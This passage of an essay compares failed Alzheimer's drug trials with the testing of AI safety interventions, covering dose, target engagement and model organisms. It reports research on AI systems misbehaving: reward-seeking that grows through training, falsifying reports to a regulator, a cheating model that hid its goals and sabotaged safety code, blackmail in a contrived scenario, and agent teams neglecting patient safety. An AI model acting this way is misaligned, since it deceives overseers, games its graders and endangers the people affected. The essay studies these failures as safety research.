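Both copies at each stage had the same task and instructions, so confusion about the instructions cannot explain the difference between them. Their beliefs about the grader can explain it, and those beliefs mattered far more late in training than early on. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. In the tests of coding habits, models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though this increase was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others. Their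 choices between users, leadership and EU law changed much less.

The experiment does not rule out that the model has a goal of its own. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values a high score for its own sake or uses the score to get something else, such as being left unmodified. These two kinds of model look the same under supervision but could behave quite differently without it, because a model with another goal would have no reason to keep pleasing the grader.

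The result may not hold for every model either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear, but Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this to show why.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form:

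change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers have some trait and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the other half earn 0.4. The covariance between the trait and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so if training copied answers in proportion to their reward, the trait would go from 50% of answers to 60% in one round. With the same rewards, a trait found in 1% of answers would rise to about 1.5%, and a trait found in none could not spread.

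According to the equation, a trait can spread without earning the reward itself. In the experiments on small language models, reward depended on the quality of an answer, and the trait spread even though it only tended to accompany quality. So a trait becoming more common during training does not by itself show that the grader was rewarding it, just as fewer cases of dementia among people on diabetes drugs did not show that the drugs prevented dementia.

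Van der Weij and colleagues predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, including reward-seeking. A model that practises one kind of task a million times can learn a trick that suits that task. If it instead practises a thousand kinds a thousand times each, it gets little practice at each trick, but working out what the grader rewards helps with all of them. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking could prevail even if it was very rare at first, provided the training was varied enough.

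This would be awkward for developers, because adding more varied examples is a standard remedy when a model has learned the wrong lesson. They can easily test the prediction by holding the amount of training constant, changing the number of different tasks, and measuring reward-seeking in each model.

### The check

Before trusting a safety intervention, a developer should change only the presumed cause and check whether the behaviour changes. What to change depends on the proposed explanation for the behaviour.

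| Presumed cause | What to change | What should happen if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion over instructions | The wording of the instructions | Misconduct falls with clear wording and returns with vague wording |
| Reward-seeking | The model's belief about what the grader rewards | Behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference |
| A goal of the model's own | What the model stands to gain or lose by misbehaving | Misconduct varies with the stakes, even if beliefs about the grader stay the same |

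Medical researchers can seldom change one cause alone, and the A673T variant is a rare natural example of such a change. An AI developer can make one using copies of a model. The developer can also return to a copy saved before the problem appeared and train it differently, which would show whether removing the cause early works when removing it late does not.

The check can still mislead developers. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied unwanted habits of a Gemini model, including confusion about dates and, in a contrived scenario, blackmail. The model had learned from examples written by another model, its teacher. Filtering out the examples that show bad behaviour, the obvious suspects, often works badly. Dropping certain small sets of prompts from training cured neither habit, but both disappeared when the researchers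 kept the same prompts and had a different teacher write the answers. They concluded that the habits came largely from the teacher, though they could not say which features of its answers carried them. Swapping teachers also adds new answers as well as removing the old ones, so the new answers may have corrected a habit that the rest of the training data was still teaching.

Removing a correctly identified cause can still do harm, as it did with BACE. Højmark and colleagues describe work at Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of its grader. This changed the model's behaviour, so the representation was part of the cause, but the model's training reward also fell. The model may have scored lower because it cheated less, which is what a developer would want, or because it had become worse at honest work. Either would lower the reward,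 so the developer would also need someone to check the quality of the work itself.

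## Does the treatment reach its target at sufficient strength?

A drug aimed at a real cause of a disease can still fail because too little of it reaches its target. A pill for Alzheimer's has to pass from the gut into the blood, cross the blood-brain barrier (the tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels) and then change its target enough to matter. If it falls short at any step, the people in the trial have in effect gone untreated, and their decline doesn't show whether the target was the right one.

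### Drugs that fell short

Several well-known drugs against amyloid failed in this way, according to Haass and Selkoe (2022), in *If amyloid drives Alzheimer disease*. Both biologists defend the amyloid hypothesis. They explain the failures as follows:

| Treatment | Intended action | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AN1792 | Vaccinate people against amyloid | Meningitis ended the trial after one or two doses |
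| R-flurbiprofen | Change how gamma-secretase cuts amyloid | Very little entered the brain |
| Tramiprosate | Keep small clumps of amyloid from attaching to other molecules | No evidence that it lowered amyloid |
| Scyllo-inositol | Stop amyloid from clumping | No evidence that it lowered amyloid |
| Semagacestat | Block gamma-secretase | The harmful dose was less than three times the effective one |
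| Bapineuzumab | Bind amyloid | ARIA, then a new discovery, led to very low doses |
| Solanezumab | Bind single molecules of amyloid | No documented effect on plaques; about 25% of participants did not have Alzheimer's |
| Five BACE inhibitors | Block BACE | Side effects from blocking the enzyme's other work halted most trials |

R-flurbiprofen is the clearest case of a drug that did not reach its target. It mostly stayed out of the brain, so its trial could not have shown whether the target was a good one. The cases of tramiprosate and scyllo-inositol are less clear. Haass and Selkoe say that the early trials did not measure amyloid with brain scans, which may partly explain the lack of evidence that these drugs reached their target.

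They conclude that none of these trials is rigorous evidence against the amyloid hypothesis. That goes too far for the BACE inhibitors, because verubecestat clearly reached its target and patients still did no better.

Bapineuzumab is a mixed case, and its trials did include amyloid scans. *Two Phase 3 Trials of Bapineuzumab in Mild-to-Moderate Alzheimer's Disease* (Salloway and colleagues, 2014) reports that investigators dropped the highest dose because of ARIA. People with APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of both Alzheimer's and ARIA, got only 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight every 13 weeks. Patients on lecanemab get 10 mg per kilogram every two weeks, or about 130 times as much over the same period, though the two antibodies may differ in potency. Among the APOE4 carriers, amyloid stayed roughly level on bapineuzumab and rose on placebo. So when reviewers say that the drug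 reduced amyloid without helping patients, they mean that it reduced amyloid compared with placebo. Most of the plaque was still there. The trials are fair evidence that holding amyloid steady for 18 months does not help people who already have dementia, but weak evidence about whether removing it would.

Amyloid exists as single molecules, as small mobile clumps called oligomers, and as the large deposits in plaques. Solanezumab was designed to bind the single molecules, and it did. Critics often say that this was the wrong form to bind, and Haass and Selkoe think that oligomers do much of the damage. Because the drug bound its intended target, its failure counts against the idea that binding single molecules helps patients, but not against clearing oligomers or plaques. A later trial in people without symptoms strengthens this conclusion about single molecules, since it quadrupled the dose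 and also failed.

### Can a low dose excuse any failure?

A drug's defenders can blame a low dose after almost any failed trial. Haass and Selkoe ask whether amyloid lowering has been "too little, too late", and those two explanations cover nearly every failure, since defenders can say that a weak drug lowered amyloid too little or that a strong one was given too late.

The first explanation is testable only if the developer says before the trial how much the target must change. If the drug achieves that change, and the trial is precise enough to rule out a worthwhile benefit, the dose was not the problem. Genetics suggests one possible threshold for amyloid. Carriers of the protective A673T variant make about 40% less of it throughout their lives, according to Haass and Selkoe. Verubecestat cut amyloid in spinal fluid by about 60 to 80%, so too small a reduction is a poor explanation for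 its failure, though the treatment may have come too late.

The drug company Roche tested the low-dose explanation with gantenerumab. Its first Phase 3 trial, which it stopped in 2014, used up to 225 mg every four weeks. Roche then ran two more with a target dose of 510 mg every two weeks, four and a half times as much. *Two Phase 3 Trials of Gantenerumab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Bateman et al., 2023) reports the results for 1,965 people. After 116 weeks, treated people had declined 8% less than the placebo group on the CDR-SB in one trial and 6% less in the other, but neither difference was statistically significant. The drug had removed a good deal of amyloid, but only 28% of treated people in one trial and 27% in the other had fallen below the level at which doctors call a scan positive, so supporters could still say that the drug had done too little.

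Roche next changed how the antibody gets into the brain. Antibodies are large, and only about one part in a thousand crosses from the blood. Trontinemab combines gantenerumab with a fragment that attaches to the transferrin receptor, which the cells lining the brain's blood vessels use to take in iron. Those cells carry the whole antibody across. In July 2025 Roche reported that 49 of 54 people (91%) on the higher dose had fallen below the threshold for a positive amyloid scan after 28 weeks. For someone weighing 70 kilograms, that dose is about 250 mg every four weeks, a quarter of what people received in the later gantenerumab trials. Fewer than 5% had the swelling form of ARIA, compared with about 25% on gantenerumab.

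Roche began Phase 3 trials of trontinemab in 2025. If the drug clears plaques from nine in ten patients but they decline as fast as the placebo group, a low dose won't explain the failure. If they decline clearly more slowly, poor delivery probably explains much of gantenerumab's failure.

### Diranersen and the missing dose response

Diranersen, by contrast, lowered tau at every dose tested, but the lowest dose seemed to help patients most. It is an antisense oligonucleotide, a short synthetic strand that attaches to the genetic message cells use to make tau, so they make less of it. Doctors inject it into the spinal fluid, which avoids the blood-brain barrier.

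Alzforum's *Paper Alert* describes how higher doses lowered tau in the spinal fluid more in the first trial. Higher doses also seemed to help patients more, though this was in comparison with people outside the trial. BioWorld (2026) reports that these results led Biogen to make dose response the main question of its Phase 2 trial, CELIA.

The investigators randomised 416 people aged 50 to 80 with confirmed amyloid and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Ten left before their first dose, and the rest received a placebo or one of three regimens, double-blind, for 76 weeks. The results below come from Biogen (2026), except the completion rates, which come from *Anti-Tau Agent Diranersen Slows Cognitive Decline Across Multiple Endpoints in Phase 2* (Meglio, 2026).

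| Result at 76 weeks | Placebo | 60 mg every 6 months | 115 mg every 6 months | 115 mg every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 115 | 60 | 115 | 116 |
| Less decline than placebo, CDR-SB | – | 0.54 points (26%) | 0.28 points (14%) | 0.18 points (9%) |
| Less decline than placebo, ADAS-Cog13 (a cognitive test) | – | 42% | 32% | 29% |
| Less decline than placebo, MMSE (a shorter cognitive test) | – | 50% | 34% | 38% |
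| Completed this part of the trial | 87.0% | 86.7% | 83.5% | 74.1% |

CELIA missed its primary endpoint, which was to show that higher doses slowed decline more on the CDR-SB (P = 0.21). If anything, higher doses appeared to slow decline less. Yet the drug did lower tau, its target. Total tau in the spinal fluid fell by an average of 50 to 65%, and scans of 131 participants showed less tau in every brain region examined. Higher doses also lowered tau more, according to the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation's *Diranersen Results at AAIC Provide First Evidence That Targeting Tau May Slow Cognitive Decline* (2026).

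BioCentury's *Biogen finds Alzheimer's path for tau ASO despite mixed data* (2026) reported that Biogen had no explanation for this when it announced the first results in May. The 60 mg dose may already lower tau as much as is useful, or lowering it further may do harm, since nerve cells use tau to stabilise their internal structure. Side effects may also have hidden some of the benefit. The people injected every three months had the highest rate of serious adverse events (23.3%) and the most dropouts.

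The order of the doses may also be due to chance, because only 60 people got the lowest one. In 18-month trials at this stage of the disease, individual changes on the CDR-SB typically have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. With that much variation, two equally effective doses would differ by at least 0.36 points, the gap between the best and worst doses here, about a third of the time. The average benefit across everyone who received diranersen was about 0.29 points, or 14%, which is below Cummings and colleagues' minimum of 20%.

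The cognitive test results are more encouraging. For the 60 mg dose, the P values were 0.01 on the ADAS-Cog13 and 0.02 on the MMSE, but these were not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Testing three regimens on six scales gave 18 comparisons, and if the drug did nothing, about one in 20 would have a P value below 0.05 by chance. On the sixth scale, which measured daily functioning, no dose did better than placebo.

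In November 2026 Biogen reported that the benefit of the 60 mg dose had grown by week 96 to 1.09 points on the CDR-SB, or 38% less decline. By then the trial was in an open-label extension, in which everyone knew they were getting the drug. The comparison group had started on placebo and, as the neurologist Hanul Bhandari told Volpe, had since received one dose or none. If diranersen works, that one dose should have narrowed the gap between the groups, so it cannot explain the larger benefit. The loss of blinding might explain some of it, and so might dropouts, since only about 50 of the original 60 people on the low dose entered the extension, judging by the trial's overall figures.

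The published percentages also imply that the comparison group had worsened by about 2.1 points at week 76 and 2.9 at week 96. It therefore lost 0.8 points in the last 20 weeks, compared with an average of 0.55 per 20 weeks before that. The 60 mg group lost only about 0.2 points in the last 20 weeks. A slow-acting drug could explain why the treated group's decline slowed, but not why the comparison group's decline sped up. These are estimates from rounded figures, and Alzheimer's does tend to speed up as it advances, but the pattern is a reason not to rely on the 38%.

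Biogen is taking the low dose, 60 mg, into Phase 3, and the investigators describe it as an emerging optimal dose. That may be right, but researchers can explain away a disappointing result by saying the dose was too high just as easily as by saying it was too low. If 60 mg is the best dose, it should beat both a higher and a lower dose in a new group of patients.

### Dose and reach in safety training

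The dose of safety training consists of the amount of training and its breadth, meaning how many kinds of situation the examples cover. The training's reach is the range of situations where it changes the model's behaviour. Its side effects include lost ability and needless refusals.

People use the same model in very different settings, and training in one may not reach the others. The model may answer a question in a chat window, or work for hours as an agent, editing files and running programs.

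MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a case of this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. In about half its answers to a simple question about its goals, it wrote private reasoning about hiding its real ones. When working on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

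The researchers then gave the model standard safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, including the sabotage test. A developer who tested it only in chat would have recorded a success, much as a drug company might if it measured R-flurbiprofen only in the blood and not in the brain.

More varied safety training did work, so the chat training had been too narrow. But the broader training may only have taught the model what graders reward in more kinds of situation, which would also help it pass more kinds of test. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, although it still cheated more than 99% of the time. This remedy weakened the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour. These rates don't apply to ordinary models,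 because the researchers had chosen tasks that were open to cheating and taught the model how to cheat.

Side effects also limit how strong a safety intervention can be. False alarms led Anthropic to loosen Claude Fable 5's biology filter, just as ARIA led the bapineuzumab investigators to lower their doses. To judge the looser filter, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests now get past it as well as how many harmless ones it no longer stops.

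### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model through further training, called unlearning. They usually check the result by asking the model questions on the subject and counting the correct answers. But a low score can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model still has it and has only stopped giving it in answers.

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to recover facts from models after unlearning. Their test ruled out success by simply teaching the model the same facts again. They recovered 88% of the original accuracy, which suggests that the methods had mostly suppressed the answers.

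Even perfect behaviour does not prove that an unwanted ability has been removed. For *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote, Infanger and colleagues took a model that had learned unwanted material and trained it to imitate one that had not. The hidden ability still returned quickly when they tried to restore it. They then trained a fresh model to imitate the treated one, and it picked up the good behaviour without the hidden ability. They also tried a version that needed less computing because it overwrote only part of the original model. The more they overwrote, the harder the ability was to restore and the more computing the process needed. This is the kind of dose response that CELIA failed to find.

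Leaving dangerous material out of training data also seems to work better than suppressing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats before training a model. The model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge more than ten times as well as models treated after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtering reached its target, the knowledge stored in the model, but the model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt.

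Whether suppression is enough depends on who can alter the model. If a company keeps the model on its own computers and controls any further training, suppression plus a filter may be enough. If it publishes the model's files, anyone can retrain the model, so the knowledge has to be removed.

### Measuring the effect at several strengths

To check whether a safety intervention is strong enough, a developer should apply it at several strengths to copies of the same model, then measure the change at the target and the side effects in each copy. For unlearning, measuring the change at the target means having trusted testers try to restore the removed knowledge. For safety training, it means testing behaviour in situations unlike those used in training.

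Suppose a developer wants to stop agents from sabotaging code. It trains three copies of a model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 chat examples and leaves a fourth without this training. A fifth gets 10,000 examples split between chat and agent tasks. If sabotage falls steadily as the number of chat examples rises, the training reaches agents and the smaller amounts were too weak. If chat behaviour improves but sabotage stays the same, more chat training is unlikely to help, and the developer can use the fifth copy to check whether broader training does. If sabotage falls only once the model starts refusing ordinary work, the effective amount of training is too close to the harmful amount, as Lilly found with doses of semagacestat.

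The developer should decide beforehand what results would be good enough, for example sabotage in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks and refusals in fewer than 2% of harmless ones. It should also train several copies at each dose, because training is partly random. With only one copy per dose, a weak dose could look best by chance, as one may have in CELIA.

Retesting a treatment at a higher dose is much easier for AI developers than for drug companies. After gantenerumab first failed in Phase 3, Roche took eight years to get results at a higher dose. An AI developer who thinks a safety intervention failed because the dose was too low can often train a new copy of the model at ten times the dose within days or weeks.

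## Were the right patients, animals or models tested?

A drug can act on the right target at a good dose and still fail because the trial enrolled people who didn't have the disease or had had it for too long. The drug may also have entered trials only because it worked in mice, whose disease differs from the human one. Developers of safety interventions can make similar mistakes when they choose which models and tasks to test the interventions on.

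### Participants who did not have the disease

Before amyloid scans and spinal fluid tests became standard, doctors enrolled people in Alzheimer's trials based on their symptoms. Other conditions cause similar symptoms, and about a quarter of the participants in solanezumab's early trials did not have Alzheimer's. Solanezumab is an antibody against amyloid, so it could not help participants who had no amyloid.

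Suppose people on placebo lose 2 points on some scale, and a drug slows decline by 30% in those who have the disease, so that they lose 1.4. If a quarter of each group cannot respond and loses 2 points regardless, the average loss in the treated group is:

0.75 × 1.4 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.55

The difference between the groups shrinks from 0.6 points to 0.45, and the drug seems to slow decline by about 22%. The number of people needed to detect a difference is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the trial must be (0.6 ÷ 0.45)², or about 1.8, times as large. A trial planned for 1,000 people would need almost 1,800.

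People without Alzheimer's may also decline more slowly. If they did not decline at all, the average decline would be 1.5 points without the drug and 1.05 with it. The drug would still appear to slow decline by 30%, but the difference would again be 0.45 points, so the trial would need about as many extra people as before.

Misdiagnosis can therefore hide a modest benefit, but it is a poor explanation when a drug shows almost none. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* describes two trials of solanezumab, EXPEDITION 1 and 2, in people with mild to moderate disease. Neither found a meaningful improvement overall, though in EXPEDITION 2 the mild patients did better on a scale of daily functioning. The drug's maker, Eli Lilly, then ran EXPEDITION 3 only in mild patients whose scan or spinal fluid test showed amyloid. According to *New treatments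 in Alzheimer's disease*, the 2,129 participants worsened over 80 weeks by an average of 6.65 points on solanezumab and 7.44 on placebo. Even with better diagnosis, decline was only about 11% slower on the drug, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.10).

In AI safety, the equivalent of a misdiagnosed participant is a test question that the model would have handled safely without the intervention. Participants without the disease make a good drug look weaker in a placebo-controlled trial, whereas these easy questions can make a weak intervention look good if the test has no control. Suppose a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests after safety training, a score of 95%. If it already refused 900 of them before training, only the other 100 could show an improvement, and the training fixed half of those.

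A whole model can also lack the flaw. A search for reward-seeking in Olmo 3 found none, so a remedy for reward-seeking would have nothing to correct in that model.

Screening is far cheaper for AI than for Alzheimer's, since the developer only has to run the untreated model and keep the questions it fails. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so some failures will disappear without any treatment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) allowed for this when testing groups of AI agents that arranged meals and trips for several people. The researchers repeated runs in which the agents had failed to honour one person's request, both with no change and with one agent, a lead, in sole charge of checkout. With Claude Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 47.4% of the repeats with a lead and 45.5% of the unchanged repeats, which suggests that the lead accounted for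 little of the improvement.

### Treatment before symptoms

The early damage in Alzheimer's begins 15 to 25 years before symptoms, according to studies of inherited disease that Guth cites. If treatment has to start in that period, trials that enrol people with symptoms treat them too late.

Sperling, Donohue and colleagues (2023) tested earlier treatment in the A4 trial, reported in *Trial of Solanezumab in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*. They wanted people aged 65 to 85 with raised amyloid but no cognitive impairment. Scans found raised amyloid in only 1,322 of 4,485 otherwise eligible people (29.5%). Without the scans, about 70% of participants would have lacked the drug's target, and the trial would have needed more than eleven times as many people, by the same arithmetic as before.

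The investigators randomised 1,169 people to solanezumab or a placebo for 240 weeks. On a combined score from four cognitive tests, the solanezumab group lost 1.43 points and the placebo group lost 1.13. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.82 points against the drug to 0.22 points in its favour. The investigators designed the trial to detect a benefit of at least 0.53 points, which is outside that interval, so a benefit that large is unlikely.

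A4 showed that solanezumab did not work even when started earlier, but it provides little evidence about removing plaques early, because solanezumab doesn't remove them. Amyloid rose in both groups, by 11.6 centiloids on the drug and 19.3 on placebo. (On this scale, 0 is typical of a healthy young brain and 100 of a patient with mild Alzheimer's dementia.) Participants also started at an average of 66 centiloids, so a determined defender of early treatment could argue that even A4 treated them too late.

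Foster's *When a failed trial isn't a failed drug* describes a 2026 reanalysis of A4 in which Jan Sedway, of the company NetraMark, and colleagues looked for people whom solanezumab did help. Their software picked out a group, about 46% of participants, who had a larger right amygdala and faster mental processing at the start and who seemed to decline less on the drug. The average result makes this hard to believe. If 46% of people benefited and the average still came out 0.3 points against the drug, the other 54% must have done more than half a point worse on solanezumab than on placebo. Either the drug harmed them or the software found a chance pattern, which is common when searching many combinations of traits. A new trial in the selected group could settle the question.

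The best-known evidence for early treatment comes from families with inherited Alzheimer's, whose members fall ill at a fairly predictable age. The Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network Trials Unit (DIAN-TU) gave some members of these families gantenerumab, an antibody that later failed in Roche's large trials. After the blinded trial ended, 73 people entered an extension in which everyone got the drug, at up to 1,500 mg every two weeks, nearly three times the dose in Roche's last Phase 3 trials.

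*Safety and efficacy of long-term gantenerumab treatment in dominantly inherited Alzheimer's disease* (Bateman, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly treated and untreated people got worse on the CDR-SB. Among the 53 who had no symptoms at the start, the treated rate was 0.79 times the untreated rate (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 1.32). Among the 22 treated for longest, it was 0.53 times the untreated rate (0.27 to 1.03). Taken at face value, about eight years of treatment roughly halved the rate of decline.

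This result calls for caution because participants knew they were on the drug and the comparison group included people from outside the trial. The 22 had also stayed in the study for years, and those who were doing well may have been the most likely to stay. Roche stopped the extension early, and only 13 people completed three years of it. The result is also sensitive to small changes in the analysis. In a conference abstract three months earlier, *Delaying symptom onset in Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer's Disease*, the interval for the same 22 people ran from 0.25 to 0.99, which narrowly excludes no effect. The abstract found no difference across the 53 in how soon people first showed impairment on a related scale.

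Even a firm result might not apply to late-onset Alzheimer's, the common form of the disease. Most people with this form have normal gamma-secretase activity, according to *Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2018 review by Yixiu Zhou and colleagues, whereas many of the inherited mutations alter that enzyme.

Guth calls prevention trials the only strategy that past failures have not refuted. This is partly because researchers have run so few. A much better test is under way in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3, where Lilly is giving donanemab, which clears plaques, or a placebo to people aged 55 to 80 who have Alzheimer's changes but no symptoms. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry lists 2,996 participants and up to 332 weeks of follow-up. About 800 of the participants were apparently added to study the safety of a different dosing schedule. Recruitment has ended, and another copy, *A Donanemab (LY3002813)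 Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, gives November 2027 as the completion date for the main measurements. In September 2026, Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* still described the trial as exploring whether early detection could delay the disease.

*Efficacy and safety of donanemab in the European eligible population* reports that patients with symptoms who started donanemab early had a 29% lower risk of moving to the next stage of disease by week 154 than those who started late. The early starters also had longer to benefit, so this comparison cannot show whether a year of treatment does more good at an earlier stage.

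### Early and late in training

An AI developer can intervene before, during or after training. Some evidence supports intervening early. Filtering dangerous text out of the training data worked better than suppressing the knowledge afterwards, and reward-seeking in o3 grew as training went on.

A developer who treats reward-seeking early therefore has a weaker habit to correct, but the correction has to last through the rest of training, which may bring the habit back. Treating it late can also work, as more varied safety training did on MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model.

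None of these studies isolates timing, because the early and late treatments differed in other ways. A developer could isolate it by giving the same safety examples to copies of one model, each at a different point in training, and then comparing the fully trained copies. This might take days or weeks with a small model, whereas the equivalent experiment in Alzheimer's would take decades. Repeating it with a full-size model would be expensive, though, and the best time to give the examples to a small model may not be the best time for a large one.

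### Mice that grow plaques

Mice do not naturally get Alzheimer's, so researchers give them human genes with mutations found in families with inherited Alzheimer's. The animals grow plaques within months and do badly in mazes and other memory tests. Many treatments have cured these mice. Bexarotene, a cancer drug, rapidly cleared their plaques and reversed their cognitive decline, as Zhou and colleagues recount, but trials in people were disappointing.

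The mice usually used to test Alzheimer's drugs have plaques, but they develop few or no tau tangles and lose few nerve cells. Researchers can add tangles with a mutated human tau gene, but in people such mutations cause a different dementia. The mice are also young, while a typical patient is over 70 and may have damaged blood vessels or a second brain disease. A drug that clears plaques therefore removes most of what is wrong with the mouse, but a patient would still have tangles and lost nerve cells.

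Researchers can still use the mice to test whether a drug enters the brain and clears plaques, which is evidence of target engagement. But results in these mice are poor evidence that clearing plaques will help a patient, because researchers caused the animals' disease by giving them too much amyloid.

### Model organisms in AI

Model organisms raise the same difficulty. A researcher who trains a flaw into a model knows what the flaw is and how it got there, and can check whether a remedy removes it. Waiting for a dangerous flaw to arise by itself would be slower and riskier, and nobody would be certain of the right diagnosis. Højmark and colleagues made good use of this by checking their method on model organisms before applying it to o3.

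It is less certain that implanted flaws resemble natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), compared the internal activity of models before and after training on one narrow subject. The difference revealed the subject even when the models were processing unrelated text. A method that detects a hidden flaw in such a model may be picking up these traces, which a flaw acquired over months of varied training might not leave. Mixing ordinary text into the narrow training largely removed the traces, so researchers can use this method to make more realistic model organisms.

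A fix that works by finding and deleting the training examples that caused a flaw could also do well on a model organism and badly on Gemini. Researchers know which examples caused a model organism's flaw because they wrote them, but Engels and Nanda (2026) found no such clear source for Gemini's habits.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' cheating model falls in between. The researchers taught it how to cheat, but it began sabotaging without being trained to, so it is a better stand-in for a natural flaw than a model trained directly on examples of sabotage.

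Unlike drug companies, AI developers can also save copies of models that developed flaws on their own, as OpenAI did with o3, and test a remedy on those. It makes sense to test the remedy first on a model organism, where the answer is known, and then on a saved copy with a similar natural flaw. A remedy that works only on the model organism has achieved no more than bexarotene did in mice.

### From one model to a team

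Developers usually test one model talking to one user, and many safety benchmarks consist of single exchanges. But companies now also run teams of agents that divide up a job. In April 2026, Shen, Zhu and colleagues reported in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that, across 12 consulting and software tasks, teams met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical rules less closely.

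Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, investigated why. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the test set of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the minimum needed to reach 95%, would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not meet both goals. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

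A single agent did each task, and so did a team of nine copies of the same model. The team's manager split the work into eight parts for eight programmers, who couldn't talk to one another. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The table shows the difference between the teams' safety scores and the single agent's, in percentage points. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in the first task and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second.

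| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap on the recommender task and the largest on the other. A developer who had tested it only on the recommender task would have concluded that it was safe to use in teams.

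Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. On the sepsis task, the single agent's average lead fell from 24 points to 4 after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours. This adjustment cannot prove causation, and on the recommender task the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

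The experiments with remedies are better evidence. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, often helped. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. It brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's level and nearly closed the gap on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. All five models are Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

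Paliskara and colleagues studied a looser kind of group, in which each agent works for a different person and all of them draw on something shared. Besides the meals and trips, their 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, and a fully booked clinic. They compared a single coordinator serving everyone with groups of agents that could message one another. The scores below are percentages of the best achievable result.

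| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, group | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the meal and trip tasks, the coordinator honoured the key request about twice as often as the group did. Larger groups also had more idle members. In the computing-budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen, though the scenarios also differed between the two group sizes.

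These scores mostly measure coordination, so they are weaker evidence about safety than the sepsis results. Some of the failures could still hurt people. In the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often gave urgent patients self-care advice or a place on a waiting list instead of an appointment.

The remedies did not carry over from one setting to another. A lead helped with the computing budget but barely helped with meals and trips, where the agent placing the order often had not yet seen the relevant message. Blocking checkout until that agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, while simply repeating the runs fixed 45.5%. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 groups to 95%, higher than with the coordinator. So a developer who has shown that a safety lead works for programmers cannot assume that one will help agents booking appointments.

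Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In the traffic experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 129 of 240 human participants had average journeys of under an hour, but none of the AI agents did. Each agent's choice was plausible on its own, but they all reacted to the same forecast in the same way, which testing a single agent would not reveal, even if the test were repeated a thousand times.

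### Testing across the largest difference

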